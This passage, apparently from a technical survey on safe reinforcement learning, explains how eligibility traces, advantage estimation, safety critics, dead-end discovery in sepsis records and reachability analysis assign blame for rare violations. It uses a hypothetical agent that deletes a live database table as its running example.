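With λ = 1, the algorithm updates each state's estimate using what actually happened afterward. Those outcomes are right on average, but any one of them depends heavily on luck. With λ = 0, it uses the next state's estimate, which varies less but may be badly wrong early in training. The choice of λ is therefore a tradeoff between variance (noise from luck) and bias (systematic error from poor estimates).

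Rare violations cause problems at both high and low values of λ. At λ = 1, the estimates come from complete outcomes, and estimating the risk of 0.08 at s0 with a standard error of a quarter of its value takes about 180 runs. For a risk of one in a thousand, the same relative precision takes about 16,000. With a low λ, a loss takes many runs to affect the estimates for earlier states, and safe runs may erase its effect before then. At a constant step size of 0.1, each visit to s2 that ends safely cuts its estimate by a tenth, so 50 such visits would leave half a percent of whatever the last loss added. A smaller step size preserves more of it but slows all learning. Testing several values of λ doesn't solve the problem, because finding the one that gives the most accurate risks also takes violations.

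Engineers who predict machine failures face a similar problem. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, treat the probability of each type of failure as a value function and learn it from multi-step returns. This lets them use fragments of maintenance records that stop before the machine fails, which training on complete outcomes would have to discard. On a simulation and on NASA's C-MAPSS benchmark, their method predicted failures better than the same network trained on complete outcomes, especially when few records ran to failure. The parallel with agents is imperfect because some of their theory assumes that every machine eventually fails, while most runs of a reasonably safe agent never end in a violation.

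Instead of a constant λ, Ramesh and colleagues' Chunked-TD uses a learned model that predicts the next state, and shrinks the earlier traces by the probability of the transition that occurred. Blame therefore passes undiminished through predictable stretches and shrinks where the outcome was uncertain. In the running example, with an accurate model, the first failed run would change s3 and s2 by 0.1, s1 by 0.04 and s0 by 0.016. Adding ten harmless, fully predictable steps would not change those numbers, while a constant λ of 0.5 would divide the change at s0 by 1,024. In small tabular problems, Chunked-TD learned much faster than ordinary TD(λ). If the model is very inaccurate, the method only falls back towards TD(0).

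Chunked-TD's trace cutting is a drawback for safety, however, because it happens at improbable transitions, and accidents are often improbable. If deleting hit the live table once in a thousand times, a loss would still raise the estimate at s2 in full, but that run would barely change the estimates for the decisions before it.

### Generalized advantage estimation

Learning the risk of each state is only half of training, because the agent also needs a score for each action. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) builds that score from the same errors:

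Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The sum estimates the action's advantage over the policy's usual behaviour. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm for training policies, uses GAE with estimates from a learned value function called the *critic*. Safe training often adds a second critic for costs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the corresponding *cost advantage*, which is positive when an action costs more than expected in that state. Training should then make the action less likely.

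Here are the scores for the failed run, again without discounting. "Untrained" means all the critic's estimates are zero, and "exact" means they equal the true risks.

| Action | Untrained critic, λ = 0.5 | Exact critic, λ = 0 | Exact critic, λ = 0.5 | Exact critic, λ = 1 | True cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | 0.125 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Skip | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
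| Delete | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

With an untrained critic, the scores depend only on how close each decision was to the outcome. With an exact critic, the ranking depends on λ. Deleting looks worst at λ = 0, because its score includes the bad luck of hitting the live table. The administrator credential looks worst at λ = 1, because the score is then the outcome minus the risk at that point, and the loss was least expected at the start. None of these rankings matches the true advantages, in which skipping the backup is the worst choice. Averaged over many runs, though, the exact critic's scores equal the true advantages at every λ. A higher λ is useful while the critic is still wrong, but only adds noise once the critic is accurate.

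GAE can fail to carry a penalty back through a long output. With λ = 0.95 and an untrained critic, a penalty at the end of a response loses more than 99 percent of its weight by the time it reaches a token 100 positions earlier. Yang and colleagues describe two methods that try to fix this in language models. VC-PPO trains the critic before changing the policy and uses different decay settings for the critic and the policy, while VAPO adjusts the decay to the length of the response.

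Many language model developers have dropped the critic and use GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same score. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) put traces back into this method in *GRPO-λ*. They prove that the GAE update can be rewritten so that each error adjusts all earlier actions through a fading trace, which removes the need to look ahead. On five mathematics benchmarks, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters scored on average more than 3 points higher than with plain GRPO.

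The gain from *GRPO-λ* probably comes from how it weights positions in the response, rather than from more accurate blame. The method uses the score of the whole response in place of the error at each token, so it has no information about which token was wrong. A variant that gives early tokens as much weight as late ones also beat GRPO. The experiments rewarded correct answers, so they don't show whether traces would help with safety violations.

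### Decisions that could have led to the same point

An ordinary trace corrects only the states in the current run. Suppose the agent can obtain the administrator credential from its operator or from an unrelated file, and each route accounts for half the runs that reach s2. If the agent gets the credential from its operator and the run ends in a loss, the trace leaves the estimate for the file route unchanged, even though both routes lead to the same dangerous state.

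Van Hasselt and colleagues replace the trace with an *expected eligibility trace*, the average of the traces from all visits to the current state:

z(s) = E[eₜ | Sₜ = s]

The agent learns this average as it goes and uses z(s) in place of e in the update. Suppose the penalty arrives as the agent moves from s2 to s3. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, an ordinary trace raises the estimate for the operator route by 0.05 and leaves the file route's at zero. An expected trace raises both estimates by 0.025.

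Applying the penalty on entry to s3 lets the method draw on every earlier run through s2, including the safe ones. If the penalty arrived one step later, as in the earlier calculation, the average would come from visits to s3, which only failed runs reach, and the first loss would give no information about the other route.

Expected traces give the same update on average as ordinary ones, with equal or lower variance. The proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If the key from the file gave wider access and s2 didn't record this, the method would spread blame from the dangerous route to the safer one. When the state is incomplete, a further setting, η, can mix the two kinds of trace.

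In the first experiment, an agent moved at random across a grid from one corner to the opposite one and received a reward 20 percent of the time. The first reward came in the seventh run. TD(0) then updated one state, TD(λ) updated the path of that run, and the expected trace also updated paths from the six unrewarded runs. Another test had up to 128 parallel chains leading to the same final state, where one run in ten ended with a penalty. After 1,024 runs, TD(λ) had an error that rose quickly with the number of chains, while expected traces had a lower error throughout. Expected traces also sped up learning in the Atari games Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. The test with chains is the closest of these to a safety problem because many different histories lead to one uncommon bad ending, but serious accidents are usually rarer than one run in ten.

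### Multi-step returns for safety costs

Robotics offers the clearest recent evidence that looking several steps ahead helps with safety. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the worst future value of a safety signal, such as how close a humanoid robot would come to falling. They replaced the usual one-step update with returns of random length, which averaged about 100 steps at λ = 0.99.

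In simulation on flat ground, the network gave warning for 99.98 percent of the time available before a fall, compared with 22 percent for the one-step baseline. It wrongly rated 0.2 percent of the states that led to a fall as safe, compared with 49 percent for the baseline. The training data contained plenty of failures because the researchers disturbed the robot at the start of every run, so the experiment tests how well the signal travels back but not how well the method works when violations are rare.

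Results on a real robot were more mixed. When Chen and colleagues threw balls at it, λ = 0.99 gave 74 percent of the available warning time and λ = 0.5 gave 49 percent. When they pushed it on flat ground, λ = 0.5 did slightly better, with 84 percent against 81. They suggest that noisy sensors made the longer forecasts less reliable in the pushing test, whereas a motion-capture system tracked the balls accurately. They advise matching the average return length, 1/(1 − λ), to the usual time before a failure. In Huo and colleagues' illustration, a mistake at step 7 becomes visible at step 50, so λ would be about 0.98.

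A long return can also introduce bias when the value function assumes the best possible behaviour from then on. *CMP* (Cheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a four-legged robot with an arm can stay safe if it receives the best possible commands later. The method works backward through each recorded run from a target of 0 for a failure or 1 for reaching the time limit, and at each earlier step it mixes the later target with the network's own estimate. The recorded commands were often not the best ones, so the longer the return, the more it understates how safe the robot could have been. The paper uses λ = 0.8 as a compromise. When commanded to reach behind itself, which it had not learned to do, the robot survived 47 percent of runs, compared with 5 percent under a standard controller. The system also altered unsafe commands, so the result doesn't isolate the effect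 of λ.

*Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) applies λ-weighted estimates of multi-step returns to both the tracking critic and the safety critic of an automated vehicle.

All these methods fix in advance how blame fades with time. *TraCeS* (2025) instead learns how much each time step contributed to a violation, using only labels on whole runs. An early decision could then keep most of the blame no matter how many harmless steps follow it, but the method needs enough labelled violations to learn these contributions.

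## Predicting violations from each action with a safety critic

An eligibility trace passes a penalty back only after something has gone wrong. A safety critic learns from the same kind of recorded runs, but it estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation before the agent takes it. Because the critic is usually a neural network, it can also give estimates for states and actions that weren't in those runs, although these estimates are the most likely to be wrong.

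The idea is older than deep learning. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011; first published in 2005) treats risk as a second value function, separate from the reward. Geibel and Wysotzki separate the two because a designer who only attaches a large penalty to accidents doesn't know how likely an accident remains. With a separate estimate of risk, the designer can ask for the best performance that keeps risk below a chosen threshold.

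### From labelled failures to blocked actions

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, built a deep-learning version called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). The procedure has five steps:

1. The designer labels the unsafe states. The label I(s) is 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. It is much easier to recognise that a robot has fallen than to list every movement that might make it fall.
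2. The agent collects runs, including some that fail.
3. A neural network learns Q(s, a), the estimated risk of taking action a in state s.
4. The designer sets a threshold ε (epsilon), the highest risk an action may have.
5. Before each action, the system compares Q(s, a) with ε and blocks the action if its risk is too high.

The third step uses the Bellman equation for risk, written for actions and with a discount factor γ:

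Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks there, and E is the average over both. The factor 1 − I(s) ends the calculation at the first violation. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared gap between the two sides:

loss = E[(Q(s, a) − (I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × Q̄(s′, a′)))²]

Q̄ is a delayed copy of the network, which keeps the target from moving with every update.

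Blocking sets the probability of each risky action to zero and scales up the rest. At s2 in the running example, blocking deletion would raise the probability of previewing the command from 0.2 to 1. A robot has too many possible movements to list, so SQRL samples several from the policy, discards those with an estimated risk above the threshold and picks among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot but limited what it could achieve in the rest of the run.

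A critic can also change the reward instead of blocking actions. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) multiplies each reward by the estimated probability of staying safe, so deleting in the running example would earn half its usual reward. But an action that is unsafe half the time can still be the most attractive if its reward is large enough, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Mhamed and Gu therefore consider raising the probability to a higher power, which shrinks the reward further.

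SQRL trains in two phases so that most failures happen where they do little damage. In the first phase, the agent practises an easier task in a setting that tolerates failures, such as a simulator. It alternates between exploring freely to train the policy and doing a few runs with blocking switched on to train the safety critic. In these runs, the agent favours actions just below the threshold, because those actions give the most information about where the boundary lies. In the second phase, the agent learns a harder task with blocking always on, and training penalises the policy for proposing risky actions. Srinivasan and colleagues choose the threshold and the discount in the first phase, because tuning them on the real task would cause accidents.

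### How far back a failure counts

The *safety discount* in the critic's equation limits how far back a failure raises the estimated risk. The table gives the risk of each choice in the failed run.

| Choice | No discount | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.7 | No discount, deletion blocked at s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator credential | 0.16 | 0.117 | 0.055 | 0 |
| Skip the backup | 0.40 | 0.324 | 0.196 | 0 |
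| Delete | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Without a discount, the administrator credential scores 0.16, so a threshold of 0.12 would block it. A discount of 0.9 lowers the score to 0.117, and the credential passes even though the danger hasn't changed.

SQRL's default settings are a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, so an action that makes failure certain seven steps later scores 0.08, which is below the threshold. Small repeated risks are also hard to detect. A walking robot with a 0.1 percent chance of falling at every step would fall in about 39 percent of its 500-step runs, but its discounted risk at each step would be only about 0.002.

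A discounted risk is the probability that a violation happens before a random deadline, rather than at any time. With a discount of 0.7, the deadline has a 30 percent chance of arriving at each step, so it arrives after about three steps on average. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar interpretation for the discounted chance of reaching a safe state.

Designers accept this distortion partly because an undiscounted risk may be useless for a task that never ends. *EigenSafe* points out that unless some policy can keep the system safe with probability 1, the chance of staying safe forever is typically zero from every state. Every action then has a risk of 1, and the critic can't rank them. Discounting can also stop the learning algorithm from oscillating between policies. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest keeping two estimates, a discounted one for learning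 and an undiscounted one for checking the threshold, which seems a sensible compromise for tasks that end.

A critic can also predict violations only up to a fixed number of time steps ahead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train such a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, gave the best compromise when they disturbed the robot more than in training. Looking 50 steps ahead tended to make the robot perform worse, because the longer forecasts were harder to learn and made the system too cautious.

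### The policy assumed afterwards

A critic's estimates, like the risks in the running example, depend on what the agent does later. Srinivasan and colleagues ran into this problem because runs from early in training contain many reckless actions. A critic trained on all of these runs would rate even a careful action as dangerous because of what tended to follow it. They therefore train the critic under the policy that results from blocking.

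In the running example, this changes which choices get the blame. Deleting has a risk of 0.50 whatever the agent does later, so the critic blocks it at a threshold of 0.12 and the agent always previews the command. The risks of the administrator credential and the skipped backup then fall to zero, as the last column of the table shows, and so does the blame for both choices. A critic that assumes the best possible later behaviour would give the same zeros.

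The zeros are correct only while blocking works. If someone switches blocking off, or the critic wrongly rates a deletion as safe, the agent may reach s2 with full access and no backup. If the critic had instead assumed the agent's usual behaviour, it would have stopped the agent at s0.

SQRL's implementation, as described in the appendix, departs from its theory by sampling the next action from the policy without blocking when it computes the training target. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that the critic was too pessimistic early in training and rejected most safe actions. If the underlying policy still tended to delete, an accurate critic trained this way would keep the undiscounted risks of 0.16 and 0.40 for the two earlier choices. Whether the credential deserves any blame therefore depends on whether the training target includes blocking.

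### SQRL's guarantee and results

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that blocking keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold throughout the second phase of training. The proof relies on four assumptions:

- The critic gives the true discounted risk for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- Any action that can lead directly to an unsafe state does so with a probability above the threshold.
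- The first phase covers all the states and actions that occur in the second.
- Every safe state offers an action with some chance of leading to another safe state.

The second assumption excludes the rare accidents that matter most in many applications. If deleting hit the live table one time in a thousand, it would violate the assumption at a threshold of 0.1. The fourth assumption is weaker than what blocking requires. If previewing were impossible at s2, the assumption would still hold because deleting would have an even chance of ending safely. But the agent would have no action below the threshold.

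Srinivasan and colleagues didn't enforce these assumptions in their experiments, which covered three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer route. It fell in about 1 percent of the time while learning. In the second, a four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5 percent of the time, a third as often as a robot trained with the same learning algorithm but no safety critic. In the third, a five-fingered hand rotated a cube. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the unconstrained algorithm became better at the task, probably because SQRL was too cautious.

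The threshold also affected the agent's route in the lava task. At 0.05 the agent took the long way round, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

If a critic is going to be wrong, a designer may prefer it to be wrong in the cautious direction. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, add a term to the training loss for this purpose:

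α × (average Q for recorded actions − average Q for actions the current policy would choose)

Since training reduces the loss, this term raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy prefers but that are rare in the records. The setting α controls the strength of this effect. Where the policy and the records agree, the two averages cancel.

Before each step, the agent samples up to 100 actions and takes the least risky one, even if none is below the threshold. The threshold itself changes during training:

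ε = (1 − γ) × (χ − recent failure rate)

where χ (chi) is the highest failure rate the designer will accept. If χ is 3 percent, the recent rate is 1 percent and γ is 0.99, the threshold is 0.0002. It turns negative when failures exceed the limit, and then no action can pass.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the failure rate after each policy update, which holds with high probability:

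failure rate ≤ χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the error from estimating the previous failure rate from a limited number of runs, Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage, and δ limits how much the policy may change in one update. ε_C is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the final term is 1,400 times ε_C, so the bound guarantees little unless the overestimate is large enough to cancel that term.

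The practical results are more convincing. On five simulated navigation, block-pushing and walking tasks, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50 percent compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. It didn't eliminate failures, even with the acceptable rate set to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Average failures dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 runs.

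Deliberate overestimation makes more sense given later evidence that ordinary critics tend to underestimate. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested critics that predict the total cost an agent will incur. They compared the predictions of two standard methods with averages over 1,000 actual runs and found that the critics consistently underestimated costs during training.

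A safety critic can underestimate risk because training selects the action with the lowest estimated cost, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. Suppose two actions each have a true risk of 0.40, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.50. The lower of the two estimates then averages 0.35. The Bellman equation passes this error back to the estimates for earlier actions, so the agent chooses unsafe actions with high rewards because they look safe.

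Gao and colleagues store recent unsafe states and add a cost to any state that resembles them. This reduced violations without much loss of performance. Adding the same constant to every estimate worked less well, and a constant of 5 produced more violations than a constant of 3. Caution apparently helps only when it is targeted at the dangerous states.

### When failures are rare

A good policy rarely fails, so its safety critic has few failures to learn from. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.00036 for one robot. At that rate, collecting a hundred failures would take about 280,000 runs on average, and a critic that always predicted no failure would be right on more than 99.9 percent of them.

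Importance sampling can get more information from each run by testing difficult situations more often and giving those results less weight. In the running example, the agent reaches s2 in 20 percent of runs, and 40 percent of runs that start there end in a loss. Multiplying the two rates gives the correct overall risk of 0.08, but losses are five times as common in test runs that start at s2 as in normal runs. The method requires knowing how often difficult situations occur in normal use.

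Long stretches of safe runs can also erase what a critic learned from earlier failures, as they can with eligibility traces. To prevent this, Ju and colleagues keep unsafe examples in a separate store and include a fixed share of them in every training batch.

They expect this to help keep the estimates accurate, but a fixed share of unsafe examples can also inflate them. Suppose 1 percent of all examples are unsafe, but unsafe examples make up half of every batch. Unless the designer corrected for the sampling, a standard classifier trained on those batches would estimate a risk of about 92 percent for a state whose true risk is 10 percent. The estimates might still rank states well, but a threshold of 0.1 would no longer correspond to a 10 percent risk.

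### Calibration and the choice of threshold

A critic is *calibrated* if its estimates match how often violations occur. For example, a fifth of the actions with an estimated risk of 0.2 should lead to a violation. EigenSafe argues that many existing critics produce scores with no fixed relation to the probability of a violation, which makes decisions inconsistent or too cautious.

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, which *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) computes by sorting predictions into groups of equal size:

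error = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |observed rate − average prediction|

A low calibration error can be misleading. If we treat each distinct score in the running example as its own group, a critic with a discount of 0.7 has a calibration error of only about 0.07, even though it understates the risk of the administrator credential by two-thirds. The safe choices, which make up about half of all actions, bring down the average because they have no error. For the robot that fails 0.036 percent of the time, a critic that always predicted zero would have almost no calibration error but would be useless.

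Designers can correct a critic's scores after training by comparing them with outcomes from runs kept out of the training data. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) tested this on systems that steer by camera images, including a simulated racing car. The uncorrected predictors typically assigned too high a probability to the outcome they rated more likely. Correction consistently reduced the calibration error, even for predictions far into the future.

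The common corrections preserve the order of the scores, so they can't fix a wrong ranking. With a discount of 0.7, an action with a 20 percent chance of causing a violation at the next step scores 0.14, while one with a 50 percent chance of causing one seven steps later scores 0.04. The second action is more likely to cause a violation, but these corrections can't raise its score above the first's.

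Poor calibration makes a threshold hard to interpret. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that designers of one common type of safety filter usually pick the threshold themselves, without formal guidance. Its method adjusts the threshold during operation based on the size of recent prediction errors. This works best when errors show up quickly, but a mistake that causes harm 43 steps later gives little warning.

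### Unfamiliar states

SQRL's third assumption, that the training data cover everything the agent will meet, is the one most likely to fail in use. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) measured the effect of this failure by testing critics on robot-arm tasks, first in familiar conditions and then with changes such as distracting objects or a different cable layout. It scored the critics by *balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracy on unsafe runs and their accuracy on safe runs, for which guessing gives 0.5.

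| Task and conditions | SQRL-style critic | SEVI |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a block from a stack, familiar | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Removing a block from a stack, changed | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Inserting a USB connector, familiar | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Inserting a USB connector, changed | 0.58 | 0.74 |

On a third task, carrying a nut to a peg, the SQRL-style critic scored only 0.52 even in familiar conditions and detected 23 percent of unsafe runs.

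SEVI's critic estimates both the risk and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk is too high or there is too little evidence, SEVI switches to a separate recovery policy, which Shithil and Liu trained on human demonstrations of returning to safety. They set both thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. The risk thresholds ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, compared with SQRL's default of 0.1. These are cut-offs on the critic's own scale, so a threshold of 0.65 doesn't mean accepting a 65 percent chance of an accident.

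During three hours of learning to insert the USB connector on a real robot, SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events, compared with 35 for the SQRL-style critic and 56 for a standard method without safety checks. Both safety methods used the same recovery policy. SEVI averaged 32 when it used predicted risk alone, so most of its advantage over the SQRL-style critic came from also checking whether the critic had enough evidence for its prediction. On the nut task, unsafe events fell by only 13 percent. Even with the evidence check, SEVI missed 43 percent of unsafe USB runs in changed conditions.

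Treating unfamiliarity as danger can also keep a robot out of safe places. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* describes this problem in an earlier method that adds unfamiliar regions to the unsafe set. Treating unfamiliarity this way also changes what a blocked action means for anyone assigning blame, since the system may have blocked it for lack of data rather than because it was likely to cause harm.

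## Finding the states from which harm can no longer be avoided

The risk a safety critic assigns to an action usually depends on what the agent tends to do afterwards. But in a dead end, the bad outcome happens no matter what the agent does, so the search for blame can stop at the step that led there. Reinforcement-learning researchers use probabilities to find dead ends, and control engineers use distances to the unsafe set, but the calculations are closely related.

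### Dead ends and rescue states

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) introduced *dead-end discovery* for intensive care. Doctors can't experiment on patients to find the best treatment, but hospital records contain many deaths. The method uses these records to learn which treatments to avoid, which may be possible even when the best treatment remains unknown.

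The bad outcome itself doesn't count as a dead end under this definition. The opposite of a dead end is a *rescue state*, from which the agent can reach a good outcome with certainty if it chooses correctly at every later step. Unlike a dead end, which the agent can't escape whatever it does, a rescue state can be lost through a mistake.

In the running example, s0, s1 and s2 are rescue states, because the agent can always preview the command. The example has no dead ends, because the records are lost as soon as the command runs on the live table. If the deletion instead took ten minutes and nobody could stop it, every state during those ten minutes would be a dead end. The agent might keep reading files and writing summaries in that time, but those actions would deserve no blame.

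Fatemi and colleagues learn two value functions, both without discounting and both assuming the best possible later choices. The dead-end value Q_D is the negative of what Fatemi and Gowda later called grit, the lowest probability of harm still achievable. The rescue value Q_R is the highest probability of a good outcome still achievable. The researchers prove that

−Q_D(s, a) = P(s, a) + F(s, a) + M(s, a)

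where P is the probability that the action leads to a dead end, F is the probability that it leads directly to the bad outcome, and M is the probability that the bad outcome comes later through bad luck, despite the best choices. A state is a dead end exactly when Q_D is −1 for every action. Without a discount, that −1 passes back undiminished through a dead-end stretch of any length, whereas the penalty carried by an eligibility trace would fade.

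The dead-end value also gives a limit on how often the agent may choose each action:

π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If an action leads to a dead end or directly to harm 80 percent of the time, the agent may choose it at most 20 percent of the time. In the running example, deleting at s2 has a value of −0.5, so the agent may delete at most half the time, but under its policy it deletes 80 percent of the time. The administrator credential and the skipped backup both have a value of 0, so the rule doesn't restrict them.

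This rule is lenient. Cutting the deletions to half would lower the risk at the start only from 0.08 to 0.05, and a quarter of the runs that reach s2 would still lose the records. The rule is also useful only while the agent still has a reasonably safe option, because otherwise it can be impossible to obey. For example, if a state offers two actions and each has a value of −0.8, the two limits add up to 0.4, but the probabilities must add up to 1.

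Fatemi and colleagues show that the rule can still protect the agent when most of the estimates are wrong. The estimates for dead ends must have reached −1, no estimate may be positive, and none may exceed the value that the Bellman equation computes from the states that follow. The agent can learn the dead-end values without working out the best behaviour anywhere else, because every action in a dead end leads to another dead end or to the harm itself. In a table, starting every estimate at −1 also satisfies the last condition, but the agent then treats every untried action as fatal. With neural networks, the condition may not hold, because they tend to overestimate values, which makes dangerous actions look safer.

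### The sepsis study

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. The records came from a Boston hospital and covered up to 72 hours per patient in four-hour steps, with 44 measurements at each step. The study grouped doctors' decisions into 25 combinations of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

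A patient's course is hard to predict from a single set of measurements, so Fatemi and colleagues trained one network to compress the patient's history into 64 numbers, which served as the state. Two more networks used this state to estimate Q_D and Q_R for each of the 25 treatments. Since deaths were uncommon, every training batch of 64 steps included two final steps from patients who died. The researchers trained the networks on 75 percent of the patients and tested them on a separate 20 percent.

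Fatemi and colleagues gave a treatment a red flag if its estimated Q_D was at most −0.25 and its estimated Q_R was at most 0.75. The thresholds for a yellow flag were looser, at −0.15 and 0.85. If the estimates were exact, the Q_D and Q_R conditions would be equivalent, because every patient in the records either recovered or died. The Q_R network is therefore a check on the Q_D network's errors. To flag a patient's state, they applied the same thresholds to the median Q_D and Q_R estimates across the 25 treatments.

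| Time before the end of the record | Treatments with a red flag, patients who died | Treatments with a red flag, survivors | States with a red flag, patients who died | States with a red flag, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 hours | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 hours | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 hours | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

The main finding, that 12 percent of treatments given to terminally ill patients lowered their chances of survival, comes from the 24-hour row. The false-alarm rate is only 0.6 percent, but survivors outnumbered the patients who died by more than nine to one. If records of that length were equally common in both groups, about a third of the flagged treatments would have been given to survivors.

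Of the patients who died, 89 percent had no flag in their first eight hours, and their estimates worsened during their stay. To see when, Fatemi and colleagues aligned the records of 151 patients by the time of their first red or yellow flag. The estimates began to fall 4 to 8 hours before that flag, and the doses of fluids and vasopressors rose sharply around the same time. The researchers describe this as detecting deterioration 4 to 8 hours ahead of the doctors' interventions. However, a doctor who waited for the flag would lose those hours, and a more sensitive threshold would produce more false alarms.

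Of those 151 patients, 77 survived, so a red flag doesn't mark a dead end in the strict sense. A true dead end requires a value of −1 for all 25 treatments, while a red flag requires only that about half of them carry an estimated 25 percent chance of death. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading red flags as mathematical dead ends.

### What hospital records cannot show

Calling a state a dead end means claiming that no treatment can prevent harm, including treatments that no doctor tried on a similar patient. The network extrapolates the effects of those untried treatments from other cases. Taking the median across treatments limits the effect of extreme errors, but there is still no direct evidence about the untried ones.

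A more serious difficulty is that doctors give strong treatments to patients who look very ill. If the records leave out something the doctor noticed, such as a patient's colour or confusion, the treatment may appear to cause a decline that was already under way. Zhang's proof about hidden information applies here, and no number of additional records can establish whether the treatment caused the decline. Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and non-survivors had similar estimated values and similar organ failure scores before the first flag. This makes it less likely that the two groups differed from the start, but only in ways the hospital measured.

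Doctors' expectations can also make a state look like a dead end. The study counts the last record of a non-surviving patient as death, even if it only marks when the staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. In one case the researchers examined in detail, the family was discussing comfort care while the patient's estimated values were low. If doctors stop treating patients in a certain condition because they expect them to die, nearly all of those patients will die, and no one can tell from the records how many would have lived with treatment.

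An engineer who studies old logs of a software agent also faces the first two problems. A log doesn't show what an untried command would have done. But the engineer can often rerun the agent from a saved state, which a hospital can't do with a patient. Fatemi and colleagues also didn't test the method at a second hospital or ask clinicians to review the treatments it flagged.

### Looking at the worst outcomes

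A treatment's average outcome can hide a small chance of disaster. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) therefore replaces it with the *conditional value at risk*, the average over only the worst outcomes. The designer chooses the share α of outcomes to include. For example, α = 0.1 includes only the worst tenth.

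In the running example, half of all deletions end in a loss, so the worst tenth of outcomes consists entirely of losses. The score for deleting drops from −0.5 to −1, and the agent, which could previously delete up to half the time, may now never delete. An action with a 5 percent chance of loss would score −0.5, because losses make up half of its worst tenth.

These examples also show that when the harm either happens or doesn't, a designer with exact estimates could get much the same effect by choosing a stricter threshold. The exact score in that case is just the probability of harm divided by α, up to a maximum of 1, so any improvement in telling patients apart must come from better estimates.

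The results fit this explanation. Killian and colleagues tested their method on 6,188 sepsis patients from a newer database. They measured how well each method separated survivors from patients who died, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original method scored 0.66 and the new one 0.79. But the original method reached 0.77 with an added training penalty that makes rarely tried treatments look riskier, much as Bharadhwaj and colleagues did for safety critics. Learning the full range of outcomes without this penalty also gave 0.77.

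The new method gave its first warning about 10 hours earlier on average. This was true for both survivors and non-survivors, so many of the earlier warnings were false alarms. Killian and colleagues do not claim that the flagged treatments caused the deaths.

### The reachability value function

Control engineers usually start from a physical system whose motion they can describe with equations. Their method, *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, is named after the type of equation they solve when time is continuous. It measures safety as a distance instead of a probability.

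The designer first defines a *signed distance* ℓ(s) to the unsafe set, which is positive outside the set, zero at its edge and negative inside. The reachability value function V(s) is the smallest signed distance the system will reach from state s onward if it acts to keep that minimum as large as possible.

A car is driving at 20 metres per second straight towards a barrier, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the barrier, the best it can do is stop 20 metres short, so V = 20. At 30 metres, the signed distance is still 30, but V = −10, because even with full braking the car would go 10 metres too far. An investigator using the value function would therefore place the failure where the car passed the 40-metre mark without braking, rather than at the moment of impact, where someone looking only at the distance would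 place it.

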